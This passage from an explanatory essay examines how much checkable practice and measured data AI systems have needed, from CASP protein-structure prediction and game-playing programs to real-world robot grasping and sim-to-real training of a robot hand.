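For single proteins, the accuracy of the check has become a limitation. Scores hardly rose between 2022 and 2024, although DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this to errors in the measurements. Some predictions are now good enough to reveal mistakes in the experimental structures. Most remaining failures are large proteins. Only three of the 21 targets or parts of targets on which no team reached a GDT of 90 came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

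A complex consists of several molecules that fit together. CASP scores the predicted contacts between them from 0 to 1. If a complex has 20 contacts and a prediction also has 20, of which 16 are right, the prediction scores 0.8. The best predictions in 2024 averaged about that. Scores had risen greatly between 2020 and 2022, when teams adapted AlphaFold to complexes. The smaller rise in 2024 may partly reflect easier targets.

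Antibodies are harder because AlphaFold relies on positions that have changed together during evolution. Two proteins that have worked together for millions of years may show this pattern, but an antibody develops within one animal's lifetime and has no shared evolutionary history with the virus it binds. The most successful team in 2024 used an older, physics-based method to generate many possible fits between antibody and target, then refined them with AlphaFold.

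Like a protein, RNA is a chain that can fold, but it is made of different units. Deep learning predicted its structure no better than traditional methods did. Programs usually found the standard pairings between parts of the chain but missed the unusual ones. The best prediction for one RNA target included none of its six unusual pairings and added one that did not exist. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is the shortage of measured structures, since laboratories released only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024. They also acknowledge that RNA may be harder to predict.

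The targets with drug-like molecules were relatively easy, because the archive already held similar molecules and proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite another test in which accuracy dropped dramatically on new combinations. Teams also had to rank molecules by how strongly they bind, which laboratories can measure as a single number. The rank correlation was only 0.42, equivalent to ordering about 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Giving the teams the measured structures did not improve the rankings.

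Only the targets with several shapes lacked a settled answer. One RNA target had two measured shapes, and the closest prediction fell between them. That prediction may have been wrong, or it may have matched a real shape that nobody had yet observed.

For the 2026 contest, CASP (2026) chose categories in which deep learning had not yet succeeded and gave antibodies and similar immune molecules a category of their own. The organisers told laboratories that a protein AlphaFold 3 could predict well was probably too easy. At the conference in Rome that November, a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took first place in several rankings, including those for single proteins and immune complexes, according to a Xinhua report by Mao and Yang (2026), *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. The team's program runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the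 best result. The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so we cannot tell from it whether antibody predictions have improved since 2024.

Predicting the structure of a single protein is now routine. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, May 2026) describes an open-source atlas of structures predicted by a newer program, ESMFold2.

### Checkability or the stock of data?

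In 2024, judges checked predictions of single proteins, complexes, antibodies and RNA in the same way, against unreleased laboratory structures. Checkability therefore cannot explain why the results ranged from nearly perfect to poor. The amount of data fits the results much better. RNA allows a particularly close comparison, because programs did far better when the archive held a related structure, though judges can score a prediction just as easily when the archive holds none.

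General-purpose AI agents show a similar dependence. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., December 2026) tested agents that write their own code to predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without them. They were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts. A Go program can make that choice by playing its candidates against each other.

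The number of measured structures does not explain everything. Antibodies are harder to predict because they lack a shared evolutionary history, and more structures might not fully make up for that. The size of the archive also does not explain when predictions improved. It grew from 10,000 structures in 1999 to 100,000 in 2014, yet scores stagnated for most of that period. Progress resumed only after researchers had many more related sequences, better ways to analyse them, and deep neural networks.

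More computing power probably helped too, but the evidence is limited. Thompson and colleagues searched about 200 papers from CASP and found usable computing figures for only five systems. Among those, ten times as much computing was associated with a gain of 6.7 GDT points. As in chess, some of that gain may have come from better methods.

Wei could call the archive an answer key that gave AlphaFold 2 fast and scalable checking during training. This is a fair reading of his law, and AlphaFold 2 fits it. But a Go program can score any game it plays, however unusual, while AlphaFold 2 could check its predictions only for proteins whose structures somebody had already measured. Its accuracy on other proteins depended on how much they had in common with the measured ones.

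The next few contests may test the importance of data more directly. The British project OpenBind aims to measure 500,000 complexes of proteins and drug-like molecules within five years, while Kryshtafovych and colleagues expect RNA structures to accumulate much more slowly. If a lack of measured examples is the main constraint, predictions for new drug-like molecules should improve well before predictions for new kinds of RNA. If both improve at the same pace, that would suggest better algorithms matter more.

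## Practice needed by game programs and practice available to machines

AlphaFold 2 learned from measurements that laboratories had collected over decades. Most game programs generated their own experience, and simulators let them generate enormous amounts of it. The table shows how long each program's training games would take if played at human speed without breaks. The assumed game lengths are ten minutes for backgammon and StarCraft II, an hour for chess and shogi, two hours for Go and 45 minutes for Dota 2.

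| Program | Training experience | Time at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | Close to 1.5 million games | 29 years |
| Deep Q-network (DQN), for each Atari game | 200 million frames | 925 hours, or 39 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 4.9 million games | 1,100 years |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 5,000 years |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games | 2,700 years |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 4,800 years |
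| OpenAI Five | Roughly 500 million games | 45,000 years |
| AlphaStar, early version | Up to 10 million games per agent | Up to 200 years per agent |

For the last two programs, the developers published the years of play, and the number of games is calculated from the typical length of a game. OpenAI (2019) says its program played an average of 250 years of games a day, apparently counting each game once. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports that in June 2018 the program was playing 180 years of games a day, or 900 counting its five heroes separately. DeepMind's figure for AlphaStar is for the version that beat two professionals in December 2018, and the final version trained about three times as long. AlphaZero's Go figure, from Silver and colleagues, covers an early run of 34 hours, and the later 13-day run used more games.

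### The same number of attempts on a robot

A robot arm that attempted a task every 30 seconds without stopping would make about 1.05 million attempts a year. It would need about 17 months to match TD-Gammon's 1.5 million games, and about 42 years to match AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess.

AlphaZero played those 44 million games in nine hours on 5,000 chips. A single chip would have needed about 45,000 hours, or five years. Each game took a chip under four seconds, which explains part of AlphaZero's advantage over the robot, but running 5,000 copies at once explains far more. A laboratory can copy a robot only by buying another one. Some teams have run many arms side by side to get practice faster, and 42 arms could finish in a year if none broke.

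The 42 years is only an illustration, because a game of chess and an attempt to grasp a cup provide different amounts of experience. Berner and colleagues put a typical chess game at 80 moves, so AlphaZero's games contain about 3.5 billion moves. A robot that adjusts its arm ten times a second makes 300 decisions in each 30-second attempt, so it would need about 11 years to make 3.5 billion. But the robot's situation hardly changes in a tenth of a second, so it would probably learn less from each decision than a chess program does from each move.

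The two tasks are also difficult in different ways. AlphaZero had to beat the strongest chess program in the world, whereas a robot picking up a cup has no opponent. But the robot has to work out the cup's shape, weight and slipperiness, while a chess program is given the exact position of every piece. Practice at one task also doesn't necessarily help with another. Plaat notes that an AlphaZero network trained for chess cannot play Go well, and a household robot with the same limitation would need separate practice for every job.

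### Is so much practice necessary?

People need much less practice. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) assume that a professional can play about five games a day. At that rate, 20 years of play comes to 36,500 games, less than a five-hundredth of AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go. People also learn from teachers and from other players' games, but learning Go clearly doesn't require playing millions of games.

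The totals also exceed what the programs needed to reach a high standard. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four of its nine hours of training, or roughly 19 million games if it played at a steady rate. OpenAI's second Dota 2 agent beat the first after training with about a fifth of the computing power.

Developers had little reason to limit the number of simulated games they used, because more were easy to generate. Berner and colleagues tested the effect of reusing pieces of play early in their agent's training. Using each piece two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times sometimes seemed to prevent the agent from becoming competent at all. They therefore used each piece about once and kept generating new games. For someone training a robot, more computing is easier to obtain than another hour on the robot, so the priority is sample efficiency,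 meaning how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience.

### MuZero's learned model

One way to get more from limited experience is to learn how the environment behaves and then plan with that knowledge. AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game, so that it can work out the position after each move. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced, searches without them. It uses three learned functions:

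- s(0) = h(o), which turns what the program observes, *o*, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- r(k), s(k) = g(s(k−1), a(k)), which takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- p(k), v(k) = f(s(k)), which gives each possible next action a probability and estimates the future reward.

To evaluate moving left and then firing, for example, the program encodes the current screen with *h*, applies *g* once for the move and once for the shot, and uses *f* to evaluate the result. A tree search like AlphaZero's compares many such sequences. Training runs the model five steps forward along the actions the program took in real play, and corrects its predictions of the rewards, the values and the search's choices. Training doesn't require the hidden state to contain enough information to redraw the screen, so the model can leave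 out scenery that doesn't affect the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, planning with its learned model worked as well as planning with the real rules. This held even when the program searched for ten seconds a move, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari games, longer searches helped much less, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

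But planning was the only part MuZero did without a simulator. It still practised in the real games, using 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or more than ten years of play. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, used 200 million frames per game, as DQN had. It used its latest network to search again through old play, which gave it better training targets without new experience. Its median score across 57 games was 731% of the human level, compared with 2,041% for the full version.

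Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, warns that simulators learned from data are only ever approximately correct and can be badly wrong about situations outside that data. When a robot plans with such a simulator, an error may go unnoticed until the robot drops something.

### Atari in two hours

The Atari 100k benchmark tests sample efficiency directly. An agent gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, or 111 minutes of play per game, and the human testers had about two hours of practice. As with DQN, scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and the human score is 100%. Ye and colleagues ran MuZero under this limit and got a median score of 23%. Their own program, EfficientZero, got a median of 109%.

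EfficientZero is MuZero with three changes. The most important is training the model to predict an encoding of the next screen. This gives the model more to learn from, because a reward is a single number and is often zero, while the next screen is always available and its encoding contains at least a few hundred numbers. When the team removed this change, the median fell to 34%.

The second change is that EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next several steps, whereas MuZero predicts the reward at each step. EfficientZero therefore doesn't have to predict exactly when a reward will come. If a Pong player stands still while the ball approaches, it is clear that the player will lose the point, but it is hard to say on which frame. Without this change, the median was 55%.

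EfficientZero's third change corrects for out-of-date experience. The rewards in an old recording partly reflect the mistakes of an earlier, weaker policy. For older recordings, EfficientZero counts fewer steps of real reward and estimates the rest by running a new search with the current network. Without this correction the median was 84%.

BBF, a later descendant of DQN, did about as well without a model or a search (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023, *Bigger, Better, Faster*). It makes eight learning updates for every decision in the game, whereas DQN made one for every four decisions. At 32 experiences per update, BBF goes over each experience about 250 times on average, compared with about eight for DQN.

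So much repetition would normally make a network memorise its early experience. BBF prevents this by partly erasing the network after every 40,000 updates. It resets the last layers to random values and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values, then relearns from its stored experience. It also penalises large weights and, like EfficientZero, trains on predictions of what comes next. Its network is much larger than DQN's, but size alone was not enough, since the program BBF was based on got worse with a larger network. A training run takes about ten hours on half of one graphics processor, so BBF spends far more time computing than playing.

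### What the medians hide

BBF's median score was 92% of the human level. The claim that it is superhuman rests on its interquartile mean of 104.5%, which is the average after leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs. EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games and BBF in 12. The table gives raw scores, with the percentage of the human level in brackets.

| Game | Human | EfficientZero | BBF |
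|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 414 (1,432%) | 371 (1,281%) |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 25,558 (306%) | 3,946 (45%) |
| Kangaroo | 3,035 | 724 (23%) | 6,615 (220%) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 1,281 (15%) | 2,008 (26%) |
| Alien | 7,128 | 809 (8%) | 1,173 (14%) |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,100 (2%) | 1,233 (3%) |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 97 (0.1%) | 41 (0.02%) |

A program can get a high median score by doing well in about half the games, and the median would stay the same if its lowest scores fell to zero. The choice of games also favors the program. The benchmark leaves out Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, and Schwarzer and colleagues found the 29 games outside it significantly harder. Even so, BBF roughly matched DQN on those 29 games with a five-hundredth of the experience, so the gain in efficiency is real.

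The two hours also exclude the practice used to design the programs. Schwarzer and colleagues ran BBF 50 times on each of the 26 games for their main results, or about 100 days of play, and they ran many more tests to choose its settings. With robots, they would have had to run the machines for all of this practice.

Progress on the hardest games has been slow since then. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best program scored 1,204 in Alien, barely more than BBF. The program in *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) learned all 26 games with a single model and scored 110% of the human level overall. General-purpose models that can read images have not replaced agents that practise a particular game. *AtariBench* (2026) compared several of these models with agents trained on one game each, and the specialised agents came first in 14 of 16 games.

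### Atari with a real joystick

An experiment by Keen Technologies kept the games and the scores but made the trials physical. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a small robot that uses three motors to move an ordinary Atari joystick. A camera films the game on a five-inch screen, and a desktop computer learns from the images and sends commands to the robot. The whole system costs less than $1,000.

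The game keeps running while the agent computes its next move. The robot takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to a change on the screen, roughly as long as a person takes, not counting the neural network's computing time. The agent also cannot speed the game up, so getting as much practice as DQN had would take 39 days per game.

Hardware also wears out. In early tests, screws came loose, plastic gears wore down and a plastic motor part broke. Jerky movements damaged the joystick. The team switched to metal parts, made the movements smoother and programmed the robots to turn off a motor briefly when it drew too much current. After that, the robots ran for weeks without a mechanical failure.

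The agent, which used a method similar to DQN's, played Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. It practised each game for about five and a half hours, and the team repeated this four or five times per game with the same settings. Average reward rose in all six games, and results were similar from one run to the next. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene.

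This is good evidence that a robot can learn from a few hours of real trials, but it doesn't show mastery. Javed and colleagues measured average reward per step and did not compare the robot with human players or with the same agent in an ordinary emulator. The robot also had two kinds of help that a robot in a kitchen would lack. First, the emulator calculated the reward and displayed it beside the game as a black-and-white marker for the camera to read. A second marker changed with every new reward, so the agent would not miss one of two rewards in quick succession. Second, the games evidently restarted by themselves, since the robot played for 145 hours without anyone's help.

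The team then tested whether a policy learned on one robot would work on another built the same way. After six hours of practice, the policies did worse on the second robot in all six games, especially where timing mattered most. In Pong, the agent moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The team let the agent continue learning on the second robot in two of the games, and its performance improved. Robots that share their experience have to cope with small differences between their bodies, whereas AlphaZero could combine the experience of 5,000 chips because copies of an emulator are exactly alike.

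## Robots that learned by practising in the real world

Between 2015 and 2018, three teams trained real robots by trial and error to pick up everyday objects. Unlike the robot that learned Atari games with a real joystick, these robots had no emulator to calculate their score. The largest experiment collected more than 800,000 attempts, over half the number of games TD-Gammon played against itself.

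### Why grasping

Grasping is unusual among household skills because a robot can easily check whether it has succeeded. If the gripper's fingers don't close completely, something is between them. A camera can also photograph the bin before and after the robot opens its gripper over it, and any difference means the robot was holding something. Dropping the object puts it back in the bin, which nearly resets the scene for the next attempt.

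In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) taught a robot to grasp objects using its own trials rather than human labels. People tend to label a cup's handle as the place to hold it, although a robot could grip the cup in many other places. Their two-armed Baxter robot picked random points and angles on a cluttered table, closed its gripper, raised it 20 cm and checked a force sensor to see whether it had grasped anything. It made about 50,000 attempts in 700 hours.

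Only 8% of the random attempts succeeded, but that was enough for a neural network to learn to estimate from an image whether a grasp would work at each of 18 angles. Once the network guided the choice of grasps, 38% of practice attempts succeeded. In the final tests, the robot picked up new objects 66% of the time and familiar ones 73% of the time.

### More robots, then a better method

For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues ran 6 to 14 robot arms at a time for two months. Their network predicted whether a movement would end in a successful grasp, and the robot used these predictions to correct its course two to five times a second. The team also trained networks on only the earlier part of the data, then had each one try to empty a bin in 30 grasps.

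| Share of the attempts used | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| About an eighth | 47.5% |
| About a quarter | 36.7% |
| About half | 25.0% |
| All | 17.5% |

Each doubling of the number of attempts cut the failure rate by about 28% on average. If that had continued, reaching a 4% failure rate would have required about 17 million attempts. This projection is rough because the later attempts were also longer and more often successful, so the network probably learned more from them.

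*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) reached a failure rate of 4% on a somewhat different test, after about 608,000 practice attempts. Like DQN on Atari, the program estimates Q(s, a), the future reward from each action. DQN could compare every joystick move, but an arm can move in infinitely many ways. QT-Opt therefore uses its network to estimate the reward for 64 random movements, keeps the six with the highest estimates, and draws 64 more from a bell curve fitted to those six. The robot receives a reward of 1 if it is holding an object above a certain height at the end of an attempt, and loses 0.05 for each step before that.

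Because the robot controlled every movement, random actions almost never led to a grasp. The team therefore started with a simple script that lowered the gripper at a random spot and succeeded 15–30% of the time. The learned policy replaced the script once the policy succeeded in half its attempts. It learned to push crowded objects apart and to regrip an object that began to slip.

| Experiment | Robots | Attempts | Period | Success with new objects |
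|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and Gupta | One, with two arms | 50,567 | 700 hours | 66% |
| Levine and colleagues | 6–14 | Over 800,000 | Two months | 80% |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | 7 | About 608,000 | Four months | 96% |

The last two percentages come from tests in which the robot dropped each object back into the bin, so it could pick up easy ones repeatedly. When QT-Opt had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects, its success rate was 76%, slightly above the 72% of Levine's method. The last objects were often small and stuck in a corner. A later paper, *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019), reports 70% for QT-Opt when it was trained only on recorded attempts and used a different robot and different objects.

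The QT-Opt team also trained both methods on recorded attempts from its own robots. Levine's method succeeded in 67% of test grasps and QT-Opt in 87%. Levine's method had to discard recordings in which the gripper never closed, leaving about 400,000 of the 580,000, which may explain part of the gap. Both methods used the same success check, so most of the improvement seems to come from a better way of learning, as it did when programs advanced from Breakout to Montezuma's Revenge.

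### What one attempt costs

In the same laboratory's next project, *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) trained seven robot arms on 12 tasks, such as lifting a toy carrot or putting food on one section of a plate. Each practice attempt took about 25 seconds, including the reset, so the seven arms could make about 23,000 attempts a day.

At that rate, they would have finished the project's 800,000 attempts in five weeks. It took 16 months, partly because the pandemic interrupted the work and the team had to set the robots up again in another laboratory. Robot time is therefore only one of several costs:

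| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
| Robot time | 25 seconds per attempt in MT-Opt |
| Wear | The grippers in Levine's experiment wore down into different shapes |
| Damage and faults | A fault with nobody present could stop a QT-Opt robot for hours |
| Supervision | People changed QT-Opt's objects every four hours during the working day |
| Resetting the scene | MT-Opt needed bins with a motor to tip the objects back |
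| Detecting success | MT-Opt needed about 5,000 labelled images per task |

Testing a policy also takes many attempts. If two policies each succeed about half the time, detecting a difference of two percentage points at two standard errors requires about 5,000 attempts with each. At 25 seconds per attempt, those 10,000 attempts add up to 69 hours of robot time, or about ten hours with seven arms running at once. The QT-Opt team therefore worked out many of its design choices in a simulator with up to 1,000 virtual robots, although the final policy learned only from real grasps.

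Most of these difficulties are small for grasping. Folding a shirt is harder to check, because a person can see at a glance whether the shirt is folded but no simple sensor can tell. A gripper cannot detect whether the sleeves are tucked in, and comparing photographs shows only that the shirt has moved. A robot loading a dishwasher would have to check that every plate is in a slot and that no glass has cracked, even when the front row hides the ones behind. The outcomes of both tasks can be checked, but not easily over many attempts.

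Someone could judge the attempts by eye. At five seconds each, judging 580,000 attempts at loading a dishwasher would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. But someone would also have to unload the machine after each attempt. If that took two minutes each time, it would add more than 19,000 hours, or almost ten years of full-time work, so most of the human work would remain even with a perfect automatic check.

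### Success detectors

MT-Opt trained a neural network to recognise success in tasks that simple sensors cannot judge. After each attempt, the network used images of the scene to estimate the probability that the robot had completed each task. For a new task, someone spent about 30 minutes filming examples of success and near misses, such as food beside a plate instead of on it. They varied the lighting, objects and background between recordings so that the network would not learn to rely on them. People then labelled more images as the robots got into situations that the network classified poorly.

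The network used three cameras because even people often could not tell from one camera whether an attempt had succeeded. It was usually right on images from a robot that it had not trained on. When judging attempts to lift a toy banana, it missed 2% of successes and counted 1% of failures as successes.

Even a 1% error rate matters when success is rare. Only about 8% of the test images for the banana task showed a success. In 1,000 such images, the detector would correctly accept about 80 and wrongly accept about 9, so about one reward in ten would be false. Some errors are tolerable, though, since QT-Opt's policy still learned well with a simpler check that wrongly rejected 3 of the 714 grasps in its main test.

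A success detector also makes each attempt useful for several tasks. If a robot reaches for a carrot and picks up a sausage, the attempt counts as a failure at lifting the carrot and a success at lifting the sausage. A policy trained only to lift the sausage, using 12,000 successes and 4,600 failures, succeeded 3% of the time. The shared policy, trained on the same successes and many more failures from other tasks, succeeded 39% of the time.

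Results were still uneven. The shared policy lifted any object at all in 89% of attempts, after 635,000 practice attempts at that task, but lifted a particular box in only 29%, after about 6,000. The amount of practice may explain the difference. The detector's accuracy doesn't, because it was about the same for both tasks.

### Tasks that reset each other

A motor can tip toys from one bin into another, but it cannot put an object back into a robot's hand. Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, taught a four-fingered hand on an arm to do this as part of its practice. The main task was to turn a three-pronged object in the palm until it faced a chosen way. When the hand dropped the object, the robot practised a sequence of other tasks:

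1. Push the object back to the centre of the table.
2. Pick it up.
3. Flip the hand over so that the object rests in the palm.
4. Turn the object again.

If one step failed, the robot went back to an earlier one. At first it spent most of its time pushing the object to the centre, but it reached the later steps more often as it improved. After about 60 hours without human help, it succeeded at the main task 70% of the time. In a second experiment, the robot practised inserting a pipe into a fitting on the wall and removing it. Its success rate passed 60% after about 25 hours.

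This saved a great deal of human labour during training but required more preparation. The team decided which tasks should follow which, and programmed the arm's movements for picking the object up. They also tracked the object with a motion-capture system, which most kitchens don't have. The method also requires every failure to be reversible, and a robot that breaks a plate can't practise with it again.

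Limits on movement prevent some of this damage. QT-Opt's robots could not move outside a fixed region, which stopped them from hitting their surroundings. But small objects sometimes rolled into corners beyond those limits, where no policy could have picked them up. Stricter limits make practice safer but reduce what the robot can learn.

### Learning in minutes or hours

Later robots needed much less practice for some tasks. In 2022 Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine trained a four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes, without a simulator. Walking suits practice because the robot can be rewarded for its forward speed many times a second and, unless it falls, can go straight from one step to the next.

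Assembly has neither advantage. HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals with this by having a person help the robot during practice. The robot starts with a few human demonstrations, and the person takes over when it is about to go wrong. These corrections join its training data, so it doesn't have to discover every useful movement by chance. The robot learned tasks such as inserting memory into a computer's motherboard, and succeeded almost every time after one to two and a half hours of training per task.

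Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SimLauncher*, replaced most of the human guidance with practice in a simulated copy of the scene. The robot then continued learning on real hardware:

| Task | Real training time | Success rate | Best rival method after the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana on a scale | 38 minutes | 100% | 58% |
| Put toast into a toaster | 42 minutes | 100% | 53% |
| Lift a can with a robotic hand | 20 minutes | 100% | 82% |

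The team repeated the training three times for each task and tested each policy 20 times. Even 60 successes in 60 trials is compatible with a true success rate of about 95%. The 42 minutes and the 608,000 grasps are also not directly comparable, because each policy worked with one set of objects and one background, whereas QT-Opt had practised with about 1,000 objects in order to handle new ones.

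Moving from simulated to real practice can also make a robot worse before it gets better. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 100 training runs on an arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car. The network that estimates future rewards has learned from the simulator, so it may overrate actions that work badly in reality. The policy then favours those actions, which takes the robot into even less familiar situations, where the estimates are worse still.

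Their remedy includes keeping the simulated experience and correcting the estimates several times before each change to the policy. If every correction leaves a fraction *q* of the error, M corrections leave

remaining error = q^M × original error

If *q* is 0.9, one correction leaves 90% of the error and 20 corrections leave 12%. These corrections use stored experience, so they take computing time instead of robot time.

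### A ledger for every attempt

Most of these projects reported training time or the number of attempts, but few recorded everything that an attempt used up. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, did so with a small arm they had printed and assembled. One policy moved a cube from a marked square to a tray, and another moved it back, so each task reset the other. Both policies had learned from teleoperated demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through the task. They used a camera to judge each result, and software to log the time, the joint movement and each time a person had to help.

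An experiment in October 2026 compared two rules. Under the first, the robot kept trying unless the cube was out of reach. Under the second, it also asked for help after two failures in a row.

| Measure | Keep trying | Ask after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robot time | 31 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Attempts | 47 | 32 |
| Success rate | 79% | 66% |
| Robot time spent on failed attempts | 20% | 26% |
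| Robot time spent returning to the start and checking | 26% | 27% |
| Robot time per success | 50 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Human time per success | 2.3 seconds | 10.4 seconds |

The experiment is too small to show which rule is better, and the difference in success rates could be chance (p = 0.21). Most of the extra human time under the second rule was spent on cubes knocked out of reach, one of which took 130 seconds to fix. Attempts to move the cube to the tray succeeded about as often just after a failure as at any other time, so stopping to ask for help gained little.

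The finding about overhead is more robust, because it was almost the same under both rules. The robot spent about a quarter of its time returning to its starting position and waiting for the result of the camera check. It had to return because every demonstration had started from that position. When it didn't, the policy for filling the tray failed in all five attempts.

Under the first rule, a person had to step in about once every nine attempts. At that rate, QT-Opt's 580,000 recorded grasps would have required about 62,000 interventions. A tray with higher sides might greatly reduce that number, which shows how much the need for human help depends on the design of the workspace.

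Telrandhe and Sharma also propose a scheduler that weighs the likely benefit of an attempt against the resources it would use. They have tested it only on the recorded data, where it never chose to ask for help. Their policies did not learn during the sessions, so the ledger records the resources practice uses but not yet how much practice improves the policies.

### Which costs have fallen

Detecting success has become easier. In 2015 a robot could reliably check little more than whether it was holding something. By 2021 a few thousand labelled images were enough to judge success at a new task, and general-purpose AI models can now look at a scene and judge the result. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a roadmap by Grid Robotics, makes such checks part of every task, so that a robot can detect, for example, that the cup it meant to pick up is still on the shelf. It also cites an evaluation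 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat trained policies on many robot benchmarks without being trained for those tasks. Robots may therefore no longer need much of the practice they needed in 2018, although practice can still improve policies that have already learned from other data.

The number of real attempts needed to learn a narrow task has also fallen sharply, thanks to demonstrations, corrections, simulation and better algorithms, but the time each attempt takes has not. An attempt took 25 seconds in MT-Opt, and Telrandhe and Sharma's robot averaged 39 seconds per attempt on a different task in 2026.

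Resetting the scene still takes a lot of work outside specially built workspaces. Wu and colleagues put the objects back by hand after each attempt and decided by eye whether to give the reward. In the study by As and colleagues, people also reset the robots by hand after every episode. An automatic success detector could have decided the rewards for Wu's team, but someone would still have had to reset the objects, for example by taking the toast out of the toaster.

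## Robots trained in simulation: walking, racing, table tennis

A simulator can reset a task instantly, for example by putting the toast back where it started. The software also tracks the position of every object, so it can calculate rewards exactly, and a simulated gripper never wears out. If access to a simulator matters most, robots should have mastered the physical skills that software simulates well before other physical skills.

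### The sim-to-real gap and domain randomisation

No simulator copies the world perfectly. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish a simulator's errors from the resulting sim-to-real gap, which they calculate as

gap = | J(sim) − J(real) |

where J is the average total reward that the same policy collects in each setting. A policy can do well on a real machine despite a crude simulator, as long as it doesn't rely on details that the simulator gets wrong. It can also do badly despite a good simulator, because reinforcement learning may find the remaining errors and exploit them.

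Engineers can make the simulator more accurate, or they can train a policy that tolerates its errors. Domain randomisation takes the second approach by training in many slightly different simulators. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table from simulated pictures with random lights, camera angles and unrealistic colours. They hoped that a real photograph would look like one more variation. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

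OpenAI then applied the method to movement. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm to a target orientation. They worked in five steps:

1. Measure the real hand and set the simulator to match it as closely as possible.
2. Pick new random values for the physics at the start of each simulated attempt.
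3. Add delays, sensor noise and small random pushes, to stand in for effects that the simulator leaves out.
4. Train a single policy on all these attempts.
5. Run the policy on the real hand without further training.

| Property | Range, relative to the starting value |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% |
| Mass of the block and the parts of the hand | 50% to 150% |
| Friction | 70% to 130% |
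| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75% to 150% |

If friction never varied in training, the policy could learn a grip that only just holds, and the block would slip if the real fingers were a little smoother. A grip that works across a range of friction levels has a margin for error. The policy also had a memory, which let it adapt to the hand it was controlling. After the policy had handled the block for five seconds, the contents of its memory could be used to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average, correctly in 80% of cases.

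The reward at each step was the reduction in the angle between the block and its target:

r(t) = d(t) − d(t+1)

A turn that cut the angle from 1.0 to 0.9 radians earned a reward of 0.1. Reaching the target earned another 5, and dropping the block brought a penalty of 20. After each success the hand got a new target, until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes in a row.

The team tested policies from five versions of the simulator on the real hand, with ten trials each.

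| Version of the simulator | Median successes in a row on the real hand |
|---|---|
| Everything randomised | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in physics | 2 |
| No added delays, pushes and similar effects | 2 |
| Nothing randomised | 0 |

The fully randomised policy had a median of 50 in simulation, so the gap was still large. Randomisation increased the simulated experience needed to learn the task from about three years to about 100, and the actual computing time from 1.5 hours to 50.

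### The Rubik's Cube

A year later, OpenAI used the same type of hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the moves, and the neural network only had to carry them out. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, state that the problem was sensing and control, not finding the solution.

People had chosen the random ranges for the block by hand, but the team automated this for the cube. Training started with every property fixed at one value. Now and then the algorithm set one property, such as the cube's size, to the edge of its current range and measured how well the policy performed. The range widened if the average result was above an upper threshold and narrowed if it was below a lower one. By the end, the simulated cubes were between 4.9 and 6.6 cm wide, and gravity varied from 6 to 14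 metres per second squared (it is really 9.8).

The policy trained for several months on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. In each real trial, the hand had to perform a fixed sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. It started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one and easier for people to set up.

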